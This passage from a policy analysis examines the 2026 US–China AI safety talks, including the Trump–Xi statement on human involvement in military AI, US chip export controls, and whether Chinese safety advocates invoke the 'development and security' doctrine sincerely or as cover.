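Advocates had the most success with their least demanding request. On testing before release, Bessent's public agenda was closer to Xiao's than the Chinese government's was. EconoTimes noted that China's summary left out both this testing and human authority over important decisions, although Bessent had named them as expected topics. The summary was only a few sentences long, so the omission may mean little, but it leaves advocates in Beijing without a Chinese text they can yet cite that commits the government to discuss testing with Washington.

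### What November produced

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the round. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin only that the round was set for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange.

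The leaders did meet, on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the agreement in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that people would take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, and the other was that no "major" military operation would begin without a person involved. The second version would not cover many smaller uses, such as a drone choosing a target in a battle that people had already started.

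Either version would extend the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be easy for China to accept, since its government had called for human control of weapons in a white paper a year earlier and the promise restricts no commercial product. Caixin's headline on the meeting reported a more general position from Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Until the governments publish a common text, Bessent's account is the main evidence for the military agreement.

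Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They had disagreed similarly at the White House in September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Events in November also weakened the claim that dialogue protects China's right to develop AI. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, to an export blacklist. The talks did not stop Washington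 from closing a route that Chinese developers relied on, though it might have gone further without them.

Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi may have another chance to discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though they also have tariffs to decide on there.

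### Why the talks began when they did

Advocates' language can't explain the timing of the talks, because it hardly changed. China's foreign ministry put equal emphasis on development and security in October 2023. The Geneva talks took place seven months later, and nothing followed for two years. CnAISDA launched during that gap, at the same Paris summit where the US vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

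The gap ended after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026. The model showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Chow reports that high-level concern then grew in both countries. Trump and Xi agreed to talks the following month. By September Bessent was also citing the Hugging Face intrusion. He blamed OpenAI's managers for it and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He also ruled out a pause, but the administration's position had changed considerably since early 2025, when it treated safety mainly as an obstacle.

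Trade gave Beijing a separate motive. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi spoke of "strategic stability" at the May summit to prolong the trade-war truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. On this view, AI was one of several subjects that would keep the two governments talking. That fits the decision to put He Lifeng in charge, but it doesn't explain why the governments chose an incident channel, which does little for trade.

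The framing may still have been necessary for agreement, though not sufficient. Once Washington was ready to talk, Chinese officials needed a way to agree that did not look like accepting limits on Chinese AI, and advocates had already written one. Without the framing, Beijing might have refused, or it might have found another phrase. There has been no period since 2023 in which Chinese officials discussed AI risk without it, so no comparison is possible.

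### Three readings of "cover"

"Cover" can mean shelter or disguise. Advocates might be using the doctrine as shelter for a concern that would otherwise expose them to criticism. They might also believe what they say about development and security, in which case the doctrine is not cover. Or the advocates themselves might be cover for the state, if it is using their concern to gain a place in international discussions.

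An advocate may use the framing either as cover or because they believe it. The state could be using the advocate in both cases, since officials can make use of a sincere scientist as easily as a calculating one. Singer and colleagues see both state use and sincere belief in CnAISDA. They call it a "passport" to important conversations for the Party's leaders, and a platform that gives legitimacy to the experts' "authentic concern".

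#### Shelter or belief

An advocate's articles in the Chinese press can't show whether he believes the doctrine or uses it as cover, because he would cite it either way. Comparing them with what he says when the doctrine brings no advantage helps more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of those who use the doctrine as cover drop it when they address foreigners, and that 40 per cent of believers do too, because they know foreigners don't care about Party phrases. If the two groups are the same size, an advocate's leaving it out when he addresses foreigners raises the chance that he uses it as cover from 50 to 67 per cent. It would take several such comparisons to be confident about any one person.

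The evidence suggests that some scientists use the framing as cover. Chinese experts were worried about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, well before the pairing of development and security entered China's AI rules in 2023. In 2021 a committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Zhang Ya-Qin asked for a much smaller safety budget in Beijing than in the international paper he co-signed. Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council about extinction, and he cited the principle only once in his *People's Daily* interview.

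Even so, someone who has long feared loss of control may also sincerely believe that poor countries need AI, and may mention whichever point seems more relevant to the audience.

Several policy scholars probably believe in the framing rather than use it as cover. Cai Cuihong kept her objections to securitisation in an essay aimed partly at Americans, even though many of them would read those objections as a complaint about chip controls. Lu Chuanying plays down the fear of losing control, which someone using the framing as cover for that fear would have no reason to do. Fu Ying defended open models against Yoshua Bengio in Paris, although agreeing with him would probably have pleased the audience more.

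These examples share a weakness, which is that Chinese state media published many of the texts, including those in English. Even an author writing for American readers in *China Daily* has a Chinese editor. Private conversations would be better evidence, as would the views of advocates who no longer hold official posts. The best test would be how advocates respond to a safety measure that would clearly reduce growth and on which the Party has not yet taken a position. Someone who believes in balancing development and security should hesitate over such a measure, while someone using the principle only as cover should support it.

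Another possibility is that many advocates cite the doctrine out of professional habit, without using it as cover or having thought hard about whether it is true. Officials and scholars in China use standard phrases in almost every policy document, much as grant applicants elsewhere mention their funders' priorities.

The word "cover" fits the framing badly if it means disguise. Yao and Zeng gave their warnings at a state-backed conference and in the Party's main newspaper, and CnAISDA's launch document mentions existential risk in Chinese as well as English. Officials who read these texts could hardly miss the fears expressed in them.

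#### What the state gains

If the government wanted only a place in international discussions, it would invest in representation and neglect testing at home. CnAISDA fit this pattern in 2025, with an English website and no dedicated staff. Singer and colleagues conclude that officials probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. State media also use AI safety to make other demands. On 12 November 2026 a China Daily editorial supported dialogue on AI risk and then accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

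The government has also acted at home, though declarations could have been enough if it wanted only foreign approval and a seat in international talks. The Politburo discussed AI risk in a study session for its own members. Planners put monitoring and emergency response into a domestic five-year plan, and the standards authority has begun work on a mandatory standard for agent safety. These measures could still have a narrower motive, because the same monitoring could serve censorship or protect the state against cyberattacks.

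The "passport" has also been less useful than the reading implies. Xinhua reported that a vice premier led the Chinese delegation at the September talks in New York, and it named no CnAISDA expert. China was included in those talks because it has powerful models and a large trade relationship with the United States. CnAISDA may matter more in dealings with countries such as Britain and Singapore, whose institutions had already approached or worked with Chinese bodies on AI safety. Contact with Washington is harder for CnAISDA because one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US export blacklist.

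Domestic rules would be stronger evidence of the state's motives than further speeches. If the mandatory standard for agents covers only data leaks and forbidden content, it will add little to what regulators already wanted. If it requires companies to show before release that people can interrupt and shut down an agent, and delays products that fail, the government will have accepted a commercial cost to address the danger advocates describe.
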